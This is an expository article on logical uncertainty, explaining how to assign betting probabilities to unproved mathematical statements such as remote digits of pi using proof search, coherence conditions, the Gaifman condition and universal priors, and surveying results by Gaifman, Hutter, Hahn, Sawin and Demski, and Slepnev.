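# Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements with proof search and universal priors over programs

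## Betting on facts that a proof could settle

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that the reasoner's own beliefs already prove or refute. The standard example is a remote digit of π, such as the 10^100th decimal digit. The definition of π fixes this digit, so a ticket that pays one dollar if the digit is a 7, and nothing otherwise, is already worth either a dollar or nothing. Someone with enough time could compute which. Without that computation, ten cents seems a fair price, and Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, expects most readers to spread their belief evenly over the ten digits in this way.

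A bettor with limited time still needs a price for each bet. One family of methods sets it by combining proof search with a universal prior, which gives every computer program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. Both are easy to define, but getting reasonable prices from them is much harder.

A bet on the digit differs from a bet on a coin that has already landed under a cup. A ticket that pays one dollar on heads is worth fifty cents because the bettor lacks a fact about the world and has to lift the cup to get it. A bettor on the digit has all the information needed but hasn't done the computation. That computation is long, because every known method for computing the nth decimal digit takes a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to n. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, distinguishes these two kinds of ignorance, one due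 to a lack of information and the other to limited reasoning.

*What's the deal with logical uncertainty* questions whether betting on the parity of the 10^100th digit of π is really stranger than betting on a coin that has already landed. A common complaint about giving "the digit is odd" a probability of one half is that either this statement or its negation is false, so a falsehood gets a positive probability. The same is true of the coin. The difference is that the coin could be lying the other way up without contradicting anything the bettor knows, whereas a different 10^100th digit of π would contradict the axioms of arithmetic. This is why standard probability theory can handle the coin but not the digit.

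A probability here is the price at which the bettor is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. MacFie points out that nobody can judge such a price on one question alone, since the best answer to a single question is always its truth value. Only a method that answers many similar questions can be good or bad. Suppose a tenth of the remote digits of π are 7s, and the penalty for each answer is the square of its error. Always answering 0.1 then gives an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for always answering 0 and 0.25 for always answering 0.5. According to Yuan, this supposition was unproved in 2016, when nobody had shown that π is normal in base 10, meaning that every digit and every block of digits appears as often as it would by chance.

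Mathematicians often set prices like this. If they know only that the digit is odd, a bet on 7 is worth twenty cents. A whole number near 10^100 that hasn't been tested for divisors has about one chance in 230 of being prime, because the density of primes near N is roughly 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N. When Yuan wrote in 2016, many mathematicians had a view on how likely the Riemann hypothesis was to be true, though none had a proof.

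### Theories, proofs and proof search

Logicians represent what the bettor "already accepts" as a theory, which is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose sentences are about whole numbers. It has symbols for zero, for "the next number after" (written S), for addition and multiplication, and for logical words such as "not" and "for all". Its axioms include x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), similar rules for multiplication, and a rule of induction, by which a property holds for all numbers if it holds for 0 and, whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next.

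A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule. To prove 1 + 1 = 2, which in PA's notation is S0 + S0 = SS0, the second axiom above turns S0 + S0 into S(S0 + 0), and the first turns S0 + 0 into S0. A program can check such a list mechanically. It can therefore also carry out a proof search, generating every string of symbols, shortest first, and keeping the ones that pass the check. Given unlimited time, it lists every proof. But with sixteen symbols there are about 10^120 strings of length 100, so in practice a blind search reaches only short proofs.

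A sentence is a theorem if the theory proves it, refutable if the theory proves its negation, and undecidable if the theory proves neither. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA, if consistent, leaves some sentences undecidable. A parallel search for a proof of a sentence and a proof of its negation will halt in the first two cases and run forever in the third. A search that has not halted yet could be in any of the three cases.

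PA's sentences are only about numbers, but they can describe programs. At each step of a run, a computer's memory is a finite string of symbols, which a single whole number can encode. Another number can encode the entire run as a sequence of these states. "Program f outputs x" then becomes the claim that some number encodes a run of f in which each state follows from the last by the machine's rules and the final state has halted with x as its output. If f does output x, such a number exists, and checking it takes finitely many additions, multiplications and comparisons of particular numbers. PA proves every correct calculation of that sort, so it proves every true sentence of the form "program f outputs x".

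PA does not, however, prove "f never halts" for every program f that runs forever. If it did, a proof search could determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this.

Peano arithmetic (PA) can settle the bet that the 10^100th digit of π is 7. A program that uses only whole-number arithmetic can compute this digit and is certain to halt, so PA proves the sentence "the program outputs 7" if it is true and refutes it if it is false. The obvious proof copies out the program's run and is astronomically long.

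Some bets about π may be impossible to settle. MacFie discusses an example of Gödel's, the claim that for every n there is a nonzero digit between the nth and the n²th digits of π. Gödel held that the claim's probability approaches 1 as one verifies it for larger n, and the logician George Boolos wondered at which n it would pass 0.999. The claim may have neither a proof nor a refutation, in which case no amount of searching would determine who had won the bet.

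### Logical omniscience

Under the ordinary rules of probability, pricing the ticket at ten cents is a mistake. Let A be the conjunction of the axioms used in some proof and B the theorem it proves. A bettor who is certain of the axioms gives A probability 1. Since B holds whenever A does, B must be at least as probable as A, so it also gets probability 1. The same goes for every theorem, however long its shortest proof. This is logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already believes every consequence of its beliefs. The bettor must therefore price the ticket at either a dollar or zero, but has no way of telling which.

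*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) gives a fair account of why anyone would assume logical omniscience. The classic uses of probability in philosophy of science are problems like estimating the bias of a coin from twenty tosses, where the hypotheses are few and anyone who understands the set-up can see how they bear on the evidence. Assuming omniscience does no harm there. But a student who has just learned truth tables may have to check the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is true in every row of its table, so under probability theory the student must be certain of it before drawing the first line. Pettigrew plausibly holds that a student who starts out unsure and grows more confident with each of the four rows is not irrational.

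Ordinary updating cannot describe what the student does. On learning A, a reasoner is supposed to replace the probability of B with the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of A. If A is a theorem, its probability was already 1, so finding a proof of A leaves the probability of B unchanged. If A is refutable, its probability was 0, and the division is undefined. Yuan gives a case where updating on a mathematical statement has an effect: someone who believes the axioms of PA comes to believe as well that PA is consistent. This works because PA, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency, so the statement was still open under the old beliefs. Working out more digits of π is different, since PA already determines all of them.

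Several writers recognized the problem long before anyone had an algorithm for it. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about probabilities that change through thought alone, as a chess player's do while analyzing a position. In 1967, Ian Hacking criticized the main argument for logical omniscience, which is that anyone without it will accept bets that are certain to lose money. In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's probabilities for arithmetical statements should be constrained only by the logical relations within a limited set of sentences.

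Hacking argues that whether a bettor is "certain to lose" depends on which possibilities count, and Pettigrew develops this point. If the digit is a 3, buying the ticket on 7 loses ten cents in every logically possible world, but the bettor cannot see this. Hacking counts the personally possible worlds, which are those that the bettor's observations and reasoning so far have not ruled out. For the digit there are ten of these, nine of them logically impossible. If the ticket on each digit is priced at ten cents, no combination of bets loses in all ten worlds. Updating also works again, since a proof that the digit is odd removes five of the worlds and raises the price of the ticket on 7 to twenty cents.

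Pettigrew also uses Good's theorem on the value of gathering evidence before a decision to say when logical ignorance deserves criticism. If someone offers the ticket for fifteen cents, a bettor who doesn't know whether the digit is odd declines and gains nothing. Suppose a calculation costing one cent would settle the question. There is an even chance that it would show the ticket to be worth twenty cents, a profit of five, so the calculation is worth two and a half cents and the bettor ought to do it. If it cost three cents, staying ignorant would be rational.

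This diagnosis seems right, but it is far from a procedure. Pettigrew deliberately leaves aside how a reasoner rules out a world, and the rules of probability do not fix how much weight each world should have at the start. A proof search can rule out worlds, and the universal prior is the obvious candidate for the starting weights.

### The universal prior

The universal prior applies to sequences of bits, so the sentences of a theory first have to become one. Gödel's numbering does this. Give each symbol a code, say 1 for 0, 2 for S and 5 for the equals sign, and use the codes of a sentence as powers of successive primes. The sentence 0 = 0 has codes 1, 5, 1 and becomes 2^1 × 3^5 × 5^1 = 2430. The false sentence 0 = S0 becomes 2^1 × 3^5 × 5^2 × 7^1 = 85,050. Factorising the number gives the sentence back, so no two sentences share one. Now put all sentences in order of their numbers and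 write a 1 for each true one and a 0 for each false one. To guess whether a sentence is true is to guess a bit, and to prove a sentence is to uncover one. (For an undecidable sentence the theory supplies no bit at all.)

Ray Solomonoff introduced the prior itself in 1964. The version in Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses a universal machine, one that can imitate any other computer when it has the right program. The machine reads its program from an input tape, bit by bit, and writes on an output tape that it cannot erase. Fill the input tape by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the first n tosses spell out one particular program of n bits is 2^-n. The weight of a bit string b is the sum of these chances:

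λ(b) = Σ 2^-ℓ(ρ)

where ρ runs over the minimal programs whose output begins with b, and ℓ(ρ) is the length of ρ in bits. "Minimal" means that no shorter initial piece of the program would already do the job, which keeps the same program from counting again with junk on the end. A string gets a high weight if a short program prints it, or if a great many programs do.

Suppose the first four bits are 1111 and, on some toy machine, just three programs print that beginning. (A real universal machine has infinitely many.)

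| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Share after 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 8/64 | 1 forever | 8/11 ≈ 0.73 |
| B | 5 bits | 2/64 | 1111, then 0 forever | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 11110, repeating | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |

The weights add up to 11/64, and the last column shows each weight divided by that total. Program A outputs a 1 next, while B and C output a 0, so the next bit is a 1 with probability 8/11 and a 0 with probability 3/11. If it is a 0, A is ruled out. B and C then have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and their outputs differ on the bit after that.

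If program C instead printed 1111 and then looped forever with no further output, the weight behind a fifth bit of 1 would still be 8/64 and the weight behind a 0 would be 2/64, but together they would be less than the 11/64 behind the first four bits. An assignment whose total can shrink in this way is called a semimeasure. Someone who used it to set betting prices would sell a ticket on 1 for 73 cents and a ticket on 0 for 18 cents, taking in 91 cents and owing a dollar. Neth describes two remedies, which are to rescale at every step, giving 0.8 and 0.2 here, or to treat the missing share as the probability that the sequence stops. A list of sentences never stops, so rescaling is the natural choice for logical uncertainty.

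With this set-up, thinking can change probabilities. The prior does not use the fact that position 2430 stands for 0 = 0, so it does not initially give the theorems probability 1. When a proof search settles a sentence, it reveals the bit at that sentence's position. This rules out the programs that gave the wrong bit, which can change the probability of every other sentence.

### What the prior costs

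No program can compute the universal prior. The best a program can do is run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one when it prints the string in question. The running total for a string never falls, and it approaches the true value, but there is no way to know how much weight is still to come. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can fall as well as rise. In the example, suppose B and C print their fifth bits quickly and A is slow. The estimated probability of a 1 is at first 0. It jumps to 8/11 when A prints, and if a fourth program, 4 bits long, later prints 11110, it falls to 8/15. Neth notes that these predictions converge in the limit, but with no guarantee that any given step brings them closer. Quantities of this kind are approximable, meaning that a program can compute a series of values that tends to the right answer, but there is no computable bound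 on how fast it does so.

The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. On a machine where B takes 3 bits and A takes 5, the probability of another 1 after 1111 drops from 8/11 to 2/11. If one machine can imitate another with a 10-bit translator, its prior gives any string at least 1/1024 of the weight the other's prior gives it, so the two priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. This convergence is the usual defence of the prior, but it is little help to a bettor who has only a few hundred theorems and must name a price today.

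Neth raises a deeper objection, that two defences of universal priors conflict. The defence against machine-dependence holds for the true, uncomputable priors, but the defence against uncomputability is to use a computable approximation. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any computable method of prediction fails completely on some computable sequence. Such a sequence can be built bit by bit, with each bit set to 1 if the method gives 1 a probability below one half, and to 0 otherwise. The method then never gives the actual next bit more than an even chance. Two approximations will in general fail on different sequences, in which case nothing guarantees that they ever agree, and they may even grow further apart on shared evidence.

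The bet on π raises a more direct difficulty. Suppose we condition the true universal prior on a few thousand bits recording which of the early digits are 7s. A fairly short program computes π and reproduces all of those bits, while nearly every other program that fits them has to be far longer. The prior would therefore put most of its weight on the program for π, and would value the ticket on the 10^100th digit at close to a dollar or close to nothing. This is nearly the omniscience that the bit sequence was meant to avoid. Ten cents is the right price only for someone who cannot run the program that far. MacFie concludes more generally that an uncomputable prior cannot be the right trade-off between the quality of beliefs and the effort of reaching them, and proposes making probabilities conditional on the computing resources available, much as ordinary ones are conditional on evidence.

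Turning sentences into positions in a sequence also discards their meaning. "The digit is a 7" and "the digit is not a 7" have different Gödel numbers, so they occupy different positions, and the prior doesn't require their probabilities to add up to 1. If the tickets are priced at 10 cents and 70 cents, anyone can buy both for 80 cents and collect a dollar, whatever the digit is.

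## What the probabilities must satisfy, and which demands conflict

To avoid a sure loss like the one from pricing "the digit is a 7" at 10 cents and "the digit is not a 7" at 70 cents, a bettor's prices have to respect the logical relations between sentences. Two rules are enough. Write P(φ) for the probability of a sentence φ, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". Then P is coherent over a theory T if

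- P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ, and
- P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves ¬(φ ∧ ψ), so that φ and ψ cannot both be true.

The other laws follow. T proves that exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true, so P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1, and the ticket on "not a 7" must cost 90 cents. A refutable sentence gets probability 0. If T proves that φ implies ψ, then φ excludes ¬ψ, so P(φ) + P(¬ψ) is at most 1 and P(φ) is at most P(ψ). *No good logical conditional probability* gives a single rule equivalent to both: if T proves that exactly one of s₁, ..., sₖ is true, their probabilities add up to 1.

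### Distributions over complete extensions

Coherence over PA brings logical omniscience with it, so a bettor is free to choose only the probabilities of undecidable sentences. Let C be "PA is consistent" and let D be "PA with C as an extra axiom is consistent". By Gödel's theorem, PA does not prove C, and PA with C added does not prove D. PA does prove that D implies C. That leaves three combinations, and a bettor may give them any weights that add up to 1, for example:

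| Combination | Weight |
|---|---|
| C and D both true | 0.6 |
| C true, D false | 0.3 |
| C and D both false | 0.1 |

Then P(C) = 0.9 and P(D) = 0.6. On learning C, the bettor raises D to 0.6/0.9, or two thirds.

Each row still leaves infinitely many sentences open, so it can keep splitting. A branch that has gone through every sentence is a complete extension, a consistent theory that contains T and settles every sentence in T's language. Gaifman's theorem is that a coherent assignment over T is the same as a probability distribution over T's complete extensions.

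To see why, list all sentences and draw a tree that branches on whether each in turn is true or false. Give each node the probability of the conjunction of the choices leading to it. By the addition rule, a node's probability is the sum of its two children's probabilities, so these probabilities fix a distribution over infinite branches, just as coin tosses fix one over infinite sequences of heads and tails. A node whose choices contradict T has probability 0. Any proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, so every inconsistent branch passes through such a node. All the probability therefore lies on consistent branches, which are the complete extensions of T. Conversely, given a distribution over complete extensions, let P(φ) be the total probability of those that contain φ. Every extension contains all the theorems and never contains two sentences that exclude each other,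 so both rules hold.

*Asymptotic logical uncertainty connection to random logical extensions* points out that choosing a coherent assignment therefore amounts to choosing a way to draw a complete extension at random. The theorem also shows that coherence is a strong requirement. All complete extensions of PA agree on the 10^100th digit of π, so a coherent assignment must give the correct value probability 1. Such an assignment describes the opinions of someone who already knows everything PA proves and is unsure only about statements PA leaves undecided.

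### Two lists of requirements

Coherence alone permits very odd probability assignments, such as certainty in one arbitrary complete extension. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) listed further desirable properties. The probabilities should be consistent with what the reasoner already knows and allow consistent inference from it. They should reduce to ordinary deduction when every probability is 0 or 1, and permit Bayesian learning from evidence. They should also approach the truth given enough evidence, and in particular allow a "for all" hypothesis to be confirmed by its instances.

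Observing black ravens need not make "all ravens are black" more probable. Suppose a bettor treats the colors of an infinite sequence of ravens as independent fair coin tosses, black or not black. After seeing any number of black ravens, the bettor still gives the next m ravens a probability of only 2^-m of all being black. "All ravens are black" can be no more probable than that for any m, so its probability is 0. The bettor remains certain that some raven is not black, however many black ravens it sees.

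Hutter and colleagues show exactly what it takes to avoid this. "For all n, S(n)" implies each of its instances, so its probability after the first n instances is

P(for all n, S(n)) / P(S(0) ∧ ... ∧ S(n)).

This ratio tends to 1 only if the numerator is above 0 and the denominator falls to the numerator's value. Suppose "all ravens are black" starts with probability 0.01. If the probability that the first n ravens are all black falls toward 0.01 as n grows, the bettor eventually becomes almost certain. If it levels off at 0.04, the bettor's confidence never passes one quarter. The other 0.03 is the probability of complete extensions in which each numbered raven is black but "all ravens are black" is false.

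The Gaifman condition requires the denominator to fall all the way to the numerator, which means the probability of "for all n, S(n)" must equal the limit of the probabilities of S(0) ∧ ... ∧ S(n). Hutter and colleagues name the requirement that the numerator be positive after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero does not happen. Its strong form requires every sentence that is not refutable to have a positive probability.

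The strong form contradicts the Gaifman condition. PA does not refute ¬C, the claim that PA is inconsistent, so the strong form requires ¬C to have positive probability. But for each number n, PA proves "n does not encode a proof of 0 = S0". Every finite conjunction of these sentences therefore has probability 1, so the Gaifman condition gives C probability 1 and ¬C probability 0.

Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition and weaken the other, requiring a positive probability only for sentences that hold in at least one separating model. A separating model is, roughly, a structure where a "for all" claim can fail only at an object the language can name. ¬C has no such model among the models of PA. To show that both conditions can hold together, they list all the sentences that have separating models, pick one such model for the ith sentence and give it weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so that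 the weights add up to 1. Each listed sentence gets at least the weight of its own model, and the Gaifman condition holds because every chosen model is separating. No program can carry out this construction, since none can tell which sentences have separating models, and Hutter and colleagues call the reasoning agent they sketch "fictitious" for similar reasons.

Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, starts from a reasoner with finite memory. The note describes work by Paul Christiano, Hahn and others at a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. The mathematician in this set-up holds only a finite set S of sentences in mind, and coherence applies only within S. In particular, two equivalent sentences must have the same probability only if S contains every line of a proof that they are equivalent.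 A mathematician who is certain of PA's axioms then has to accept their simple consequences, but can price the 10^100th digit of π at ten cents as long as the long calculation does not fit in S. The workshop settled on four properties that such an assignment should have:

1. A program can compute P from S, and can quickly approximate the effect of conditioning on a new axiom.
2. As S grows to take in every sentence, P tends to a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which the sentences arrive.
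3. A sentence of length ℓ has probability at least 2^-ℓ, unless coherence forces its probability to be 0.
4. After conditioning on a statistical statement, such as that 90% of the sentences in a long list are true, P gives any particular sentence in the list a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence dictates otherwise.

The floor in property 3 matches the weight that a universal prior gives a program of the same length. It limits how much evidence is needed to convince the bettor. A 20-bit sentence starts with a probability of at least about one in a million, so evidence that is a million times more likely if the sentence is true than if it is false is enough to bring it to about even odds. Hahn describes property 4 as subtle and hard to formalize, and it took up most of the workshop's discussion.

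The two lists are incompatible over PA. Coherence allows ¬C to have a positive probability, so Hahn's floor requires one, while the Gaifman condition requires the probability to be 0. Which list is better depends on whether the bettor wants to allow for everything PA leaves open, including claims that are false of the ordinary whole numbers, or to rule out those false claims from the start.

### No program computes a coherent assignment

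Suppose P is coherent over PA and some program returns, for each sentence φ, a number within 1/4 of P(φ). The program returns at least 3/4 for every theorem and at most 1/4 for every refutable sentence. Let A be the set of sentences for which it returns more than 1/2. Then A contains every theorem and no refutable sentence, and a program can decide whether a sentence is in A.

No such set exists. A program can contain a copy of its own text, so there is a program d that works as follows:

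1. It writes down the sentence "d outputs 1".
2. It checks whether this sentence is in A.
3. If so, it outputs 0. If not, it outputs 1.

If A contains the sentence "d outputs 1", then d outputs 0. PA proves every correct calculation of a program's output, so it refutes "d outputs 1", and A contains a refutable sentence. If A does not contain the sentence, then d outputs 1 and PA proves it, so A lacks a theorem. Both cases contradict the assumption that A contains every theorem of PA and no sentence that PA refutes.

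The same argument works for any margin of error below 1/2. A program that always answers 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so no program can guarantee a smaller worst-case error.

A program also cannot approximate the probability of every sentence from below, using estimates that only rise. If it could, it would have lower bounds converging to both P(φ) and P(¬φ). These probabilities add up to 1, so a lower bound on P(¬φ) gives an upper bound on P(φ), and the program could compute P(φ) to any precision by running until the two bounds were close enough. The universal prior can be approximated from below only because it is a semimeasure, whose totals may fall short of 1.

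Hahn's first two properties can still hold, with a limitation. A program may compute P for each finite S, and those values may tend to a coherent limit as S grows. But no program can work out how large S must be for a given sentence's value to come within 1/4 of its limit, because it could then compute the limit to that accuracy, which is impossible.

### The Gaifman condition and truth

The Gaifman condition causes a more serious problem than uncomputability. One example is Gödel's claim that for every n there is a nonzero digit between the nth and the n²th digits of π. Each instance can be settled by a finite calculation. If the claim is true, PA proves every instance, so any finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition the claim does too. If the claim is false, PA refutes some instance, so the claim has probability 0. The claim therefore has probability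 0 or 1 before anyone checks a digit, and its probability does not rise with each check as Gödel supposed.

This extends to every sentence of arithmetic. Suppose the probabilities of all sentences up to some level of complexity match their truth values, and let "for all x, S(x)" be one level up. If this sentence is true, each instance has probability 1, so every finite conjunction of instances does too, and by the Gaifman condition so does the sentence itself. If it is false, some instance has probability 0, so the sentence does too. Since "there is an x such that S(x)" is the negation of "for all x, not S(x)", its probability is also correct. Over PA, the only coherent assignment that meets the Gaifman condition therefore gives 1 to every true sentence about the whole numbers and 0 to every false one.

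Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic can pick out the true sentences of arithmetic. Suppose P gives true sentences probability 1 and false ones probability 0. If some formula defined P, then "P(φ) is greater than 1/2" would pick out the true sentences. A sentence can refer to its own Gödel number much as a program can contain its own text, so there would be a sentence L that is true exactly when P(L) is not greater than 1/2. If L is true, then P(L) = 1 and L is false. If L is false, then P(L) = 0 and L is true. So no formula defines P. This is a much stronger limitation than being uncomputable, since arithmetic can define the set of programs that halt even though no program can decide it.

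Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, knew this and had a reason to accept it. They were interested in empirical hypotheses and used arithmetic as the language for stating them. They added symbols for facts about the world, such as "toss n comes up heads", and fixed the truths of arithmetic at probability 1. If a coin comes up heads with probability 0.6, a simple combination of observations such as "toss 1 is heads and toss 2 is tails" has probability 0.24. The probabilities of these simple combinations determine the probability of every other sentence, however many "for all"s it contains, so Gaifman and Snir count an assignment as definable if arithmetic can define its values on the simple combinations.

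In return, they can prove that as observations accumulate, the conditional probability of any hypothesis tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds with probability 0. Two bettors who rule out the same hypotheses in advance almost surely come to agree, but the result doesn't bound how long this takes. Gaifman and Snir also show that an assignment must be more complex to rule out fewer consistent hypotheses. These results don't help someone betting on π, because they take the relevant sentences as known.

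### Provability in place of truth

Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a machine could use. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, ask how close one can come to this in arithmetic. They first show that deleting the Gaifman condition from Gaifman and Snir's framework changes nothing, because the framework considers only models whose objects all have names, and this already implies the condition. The rules themselves have to change so that they assign probability 1 to what PA proves rather than to whatever is true of the whole numbers. The result is the pair of coherence rules at the start of this section.

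Under these rules, arithmetic can define a coherent assignment. The construction goes through a list of all sentences, adding each one to PA if it is consistent with PA and everything added so far, and otherwise adding its negation. This produces a complete extension. No program can carry out the construction exactly, because a sentence is consistent only if a proof search would run forever without finding a contradiction. But a program can approximate it by accepting each sentence until a proof search finds a contradiction, then switching to the negation and redoing the choices for all later sentences. Its choice for the first sentence changes at most once, and its choices for the first n sentences together change at most 2^n − 1 times. Every choice eventually settles, so the assignment is approximable, although no program can determine when a choice has become final.

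A single complete extension gives only probabilities of 0 and 1, so conditioning on new evidence never changes them. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several complete extensions with fixed weights. For example, the construction of one extension could begin by adding C, and that of another by adding ¬C, with weights 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The mixture has P(C) = 0.9 and is still approximable, and learning C or ¬C now changes other probabilities.

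They also prove that nothing simpler is possible, since no coherent assignment over PA is computable. If one were, a program could compute a complete extension of PA by walking down the tree of sentences and always taking a branch with positive probability. Gödel's theorem rules out such a program.

Mercier and colleagues see very little value in an approximable assignment, because it gives no error bound at any finite stage. "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile," they write. They contrast it with large-sample statistics, where a scientist trusts a result that holds in the limit because the rate of convergence is known. *Asymptotic logical uncertainty connection to random logical extensions*, by contrast, counts approximability among the most important properties a coherent assignment can have. The criticism is fair for a bettor who is told only that the prices will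 eventually be right, but it is weaker if the earlier estimates must also meet some standard. Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a weaker logic in which the reasoner need not know every theorem, but does conclude B after learning both A and "A implies B".

### The cost of learning true "for all" statements

If the Gaifman condition is too strong, a natural weakening is to apply it only to the simplest "for all" statements. Logicians call a sentence Π1 if it has the form "for all n, S(n)", where a finite calculation can settle each instance. C and Gödel's claim about π are both Π1. A Π2 sentence has the form "for all m there is an n such that R(m, n)", where a finite calculation can check R for any given pair. "Program f halts on every input" is Π2, with m as the input and n as the number of steps.

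It seems that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true Π1 statement should become ever more confident of it. But such learning, together with plausible coherence properties, implies "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for some short true Π2 statements, in the words of MIRI's *New report* (2014). Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed this in July 2013, in a report that MIRI released the following year.

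One self-referring sentence is enough to see why. Let P be coherent over PA and approximable, let pₙ(φ) be the nth estimate of P(φ), and suppose that P gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. Let L be the Π2 sentence

for every k ≥ 1 there is an n > k such that pₙ(L) < 1/k.

Suppose L is false. Then for some k, every estimate pₙ(L) after the kth is at least 1/k. That is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. It implies ¬L, so P(¬L) = 1 and P(L) = 0. But then the estimates of P(L) tend to 0, so some estimate after the kth is below 1/k, a contradiction. So L is true, and its estimates fall below 1/k for every k. Since they converge, they converge to 0. P therefore assigns probability 0 to a true sentence, and conditioning on L cannot correct this, because it would require dividing by P(L), which is 0.

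Requiring slightly less than certainty hardly helps. If P gives every true Π1 sentence a probability of at least 0.99, the same reasoning shows that replacing 1/k in L with 0.011 produces a true sentence whose probability is at most 0.011.

The conflict also arises without self-referential sentences. Suppose again that true Π1 sentences get probability 1. If a program f runs forever on some input, then "f never halts on this input" is a true Π1 sentence, so "f halts on every input" has probability 0. Suppose also that "f halts on every input" had probability at least 0.01 whenever it was true. Checking whether the estimates settled above or below 0.005 would then separate the programs that halt on every input from those that don't, revising the answer for each only finitely many times. Computability theory rules out any such method. The sentence must therefore have probability below 0.01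 for infinitely many programs that halt on every input, since a method could memorize a finite number of exceptions. The same is true of any other threshold above 0.

These demands cannot all be met. Hahn's floor keeps every true Π2 sentence above probability 0, but in doing so it keeps the probability of ¬C above 0, and that of C below 1, forever. Checking more instances of C cannot raise its probability to 1, because PA proves all of them and they already have probability 1. Another option is to let the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to less than 1, as in a semimeasure, which gives up coherence. For betting, the floor seems the better choice, since a bettor loses far less from a small permanent doubt about a true sentence than from certainty in a false one.

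A bettor might also want to assign probability 1 only to sentences that follow from what the bettor has learned. According to *No good logical conditional probability*, no assignment keeps this property when one conditions on arbitrary theories. For some sentence s, one can build an infinite theory from sentences that each count as evidence for s. Each raises the odds of s by a finite factor, but together they raise its probability to 1, even though the theory does not prove s.

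### Conditions on the finite stages

Coherence, approximability and the floor can all hold at once. For each sentence φ that PA does not refute, we can build a complete extension by the procedure above, starting with φ, and give it weight 2^-ℓ, where ℓ is the length of φ in bits. If no sentence's code begins with another's, these weights add up to at most 1, and we can assign the remainder to any fixed complete extension. A program approximates the mixture by treating every φ as irrefutable until a proof search finds a refutation.

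This determines what the estimates converge to, but a bettor has to rely on the current estimates. A program could assign probability 1/2 to every possible value of a remote digit of π until it had computed the digit, and its estimates would still have a coherent limit. Ruling this out requires conditions on the estimates made while the relevant proofs are still too long to find.

Such conditions usually concern a quickly computable sequence, which is a list of statements whose nth member a program can write down in time polynomial in n. For example, the nth statement could be "The 10^n-th digit of π is a 7." A program can write this statement quickly, but computing the digit by any known method takes at least on the order of 10^n steps. Replacing 7 with each of the other digits gives nine more sequences. At stage n, the estimates for the ten nth members should add up to nearly 1, with the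 error shrinking as n grows, even though the digit is still unknown. Estimates of 1/2 for each statement fail badly because they add up to 5. If no quick program can find a pattern in these digits, each estimate should also approach 1/10.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proposes a condition of this kind, uniform coherence, and proves that any method satisfying it approximates a coherent assignment in the limit. The paper leaves open whether such a method exists. Inductive coherence also constrains estimates along quickly computable sequences. The logical induction criterion treats probabilities as prices and requires that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from them.

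## Updating a universal prior on statements already proved

One way to get prices for unproved statements is to take the universal prior and correct it with whatever a proof search has found so far. Vladimir Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2018), in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, proposed this procedure:

1. Number the sentences of PA, and let bit N of an infinite sequence stand for the Nth sentence.
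2. Go through all possible proofs in PA in order of length.
3. When a proof establishes sentence N, set bit N to 1. When a proof refutes it, set bit N to 0.
4. Condition the universal prior on every bit set so far.
5. For each sentence still open, use the resulting probability of a 1 at its position as the price of the ticket. Then return to step 2.

The known bits can lie anywhere in the sequence, whereas ordinary sequence prediction reveals them in order. Consider again the toy programs A (1 forever, weight 8/64), B (1111, then 0 forever, weight 2/64) and C (11110 repeating, weight 1/64). After proofs of the first four sentences, the fifth has probability 8/11, or 0.73. Suppose the search now proves the sixth sentence while the fifth is still open. B is ruled out because its sixth bit is 0, and the probability of the fifth sentence rises to 8/9, or 0.89. If the search had refuted the sixth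 sentence instead, only B would have remained, and the probability of the fifth would have fallen to 0.

The probability of every sentence that PA proves or refutes eventually reaches 1 or 0, because the search finds a proof or refutation and step 3 then fixes the bit "by fiat", as Slepnev puts it. This guarantee is weak, since a bettor who charges 50 cents for every ticket until a proof turns up also meets it. A direct calculation of the 10^100th digit of π would settle a bet on it long before a blind search reached the obvious proof, which has more than 10^100 symbols. The search never fixes a bit for an undecidable sentence, but Slepnev did not mind this because he regarded many such sentences as "basically hallucinations".

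The procedure's value therefore depends on the probabilities it assigns before the proofs arrive. Slepnev expected these to become accurate long before the search found the proofs, because the universal prior would pick up computable regularities in the bits, such as the rule that B is provable whenever A and "A implies B" are. He retracted the argument when Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that nobody had proved this. The procedure is still well defined, but it has other difficulties.

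### Bits that stand for sentences

Demski had considered this use of the universal prior in 2012, in *Logical Prior Probability*, and rejected it because the prior ignores the logical links between bits, as in the example of the tickets on "a 7" and "not a 7". Even after conditioning on a sentence A, the prior still gives ¬A some probability. Slepnev's proof search eventually corrects each such pair, since a proof of A needs only a few more lines to become a refutation of ¬A, but it corrects them one at a time, and infinitely many always remain.

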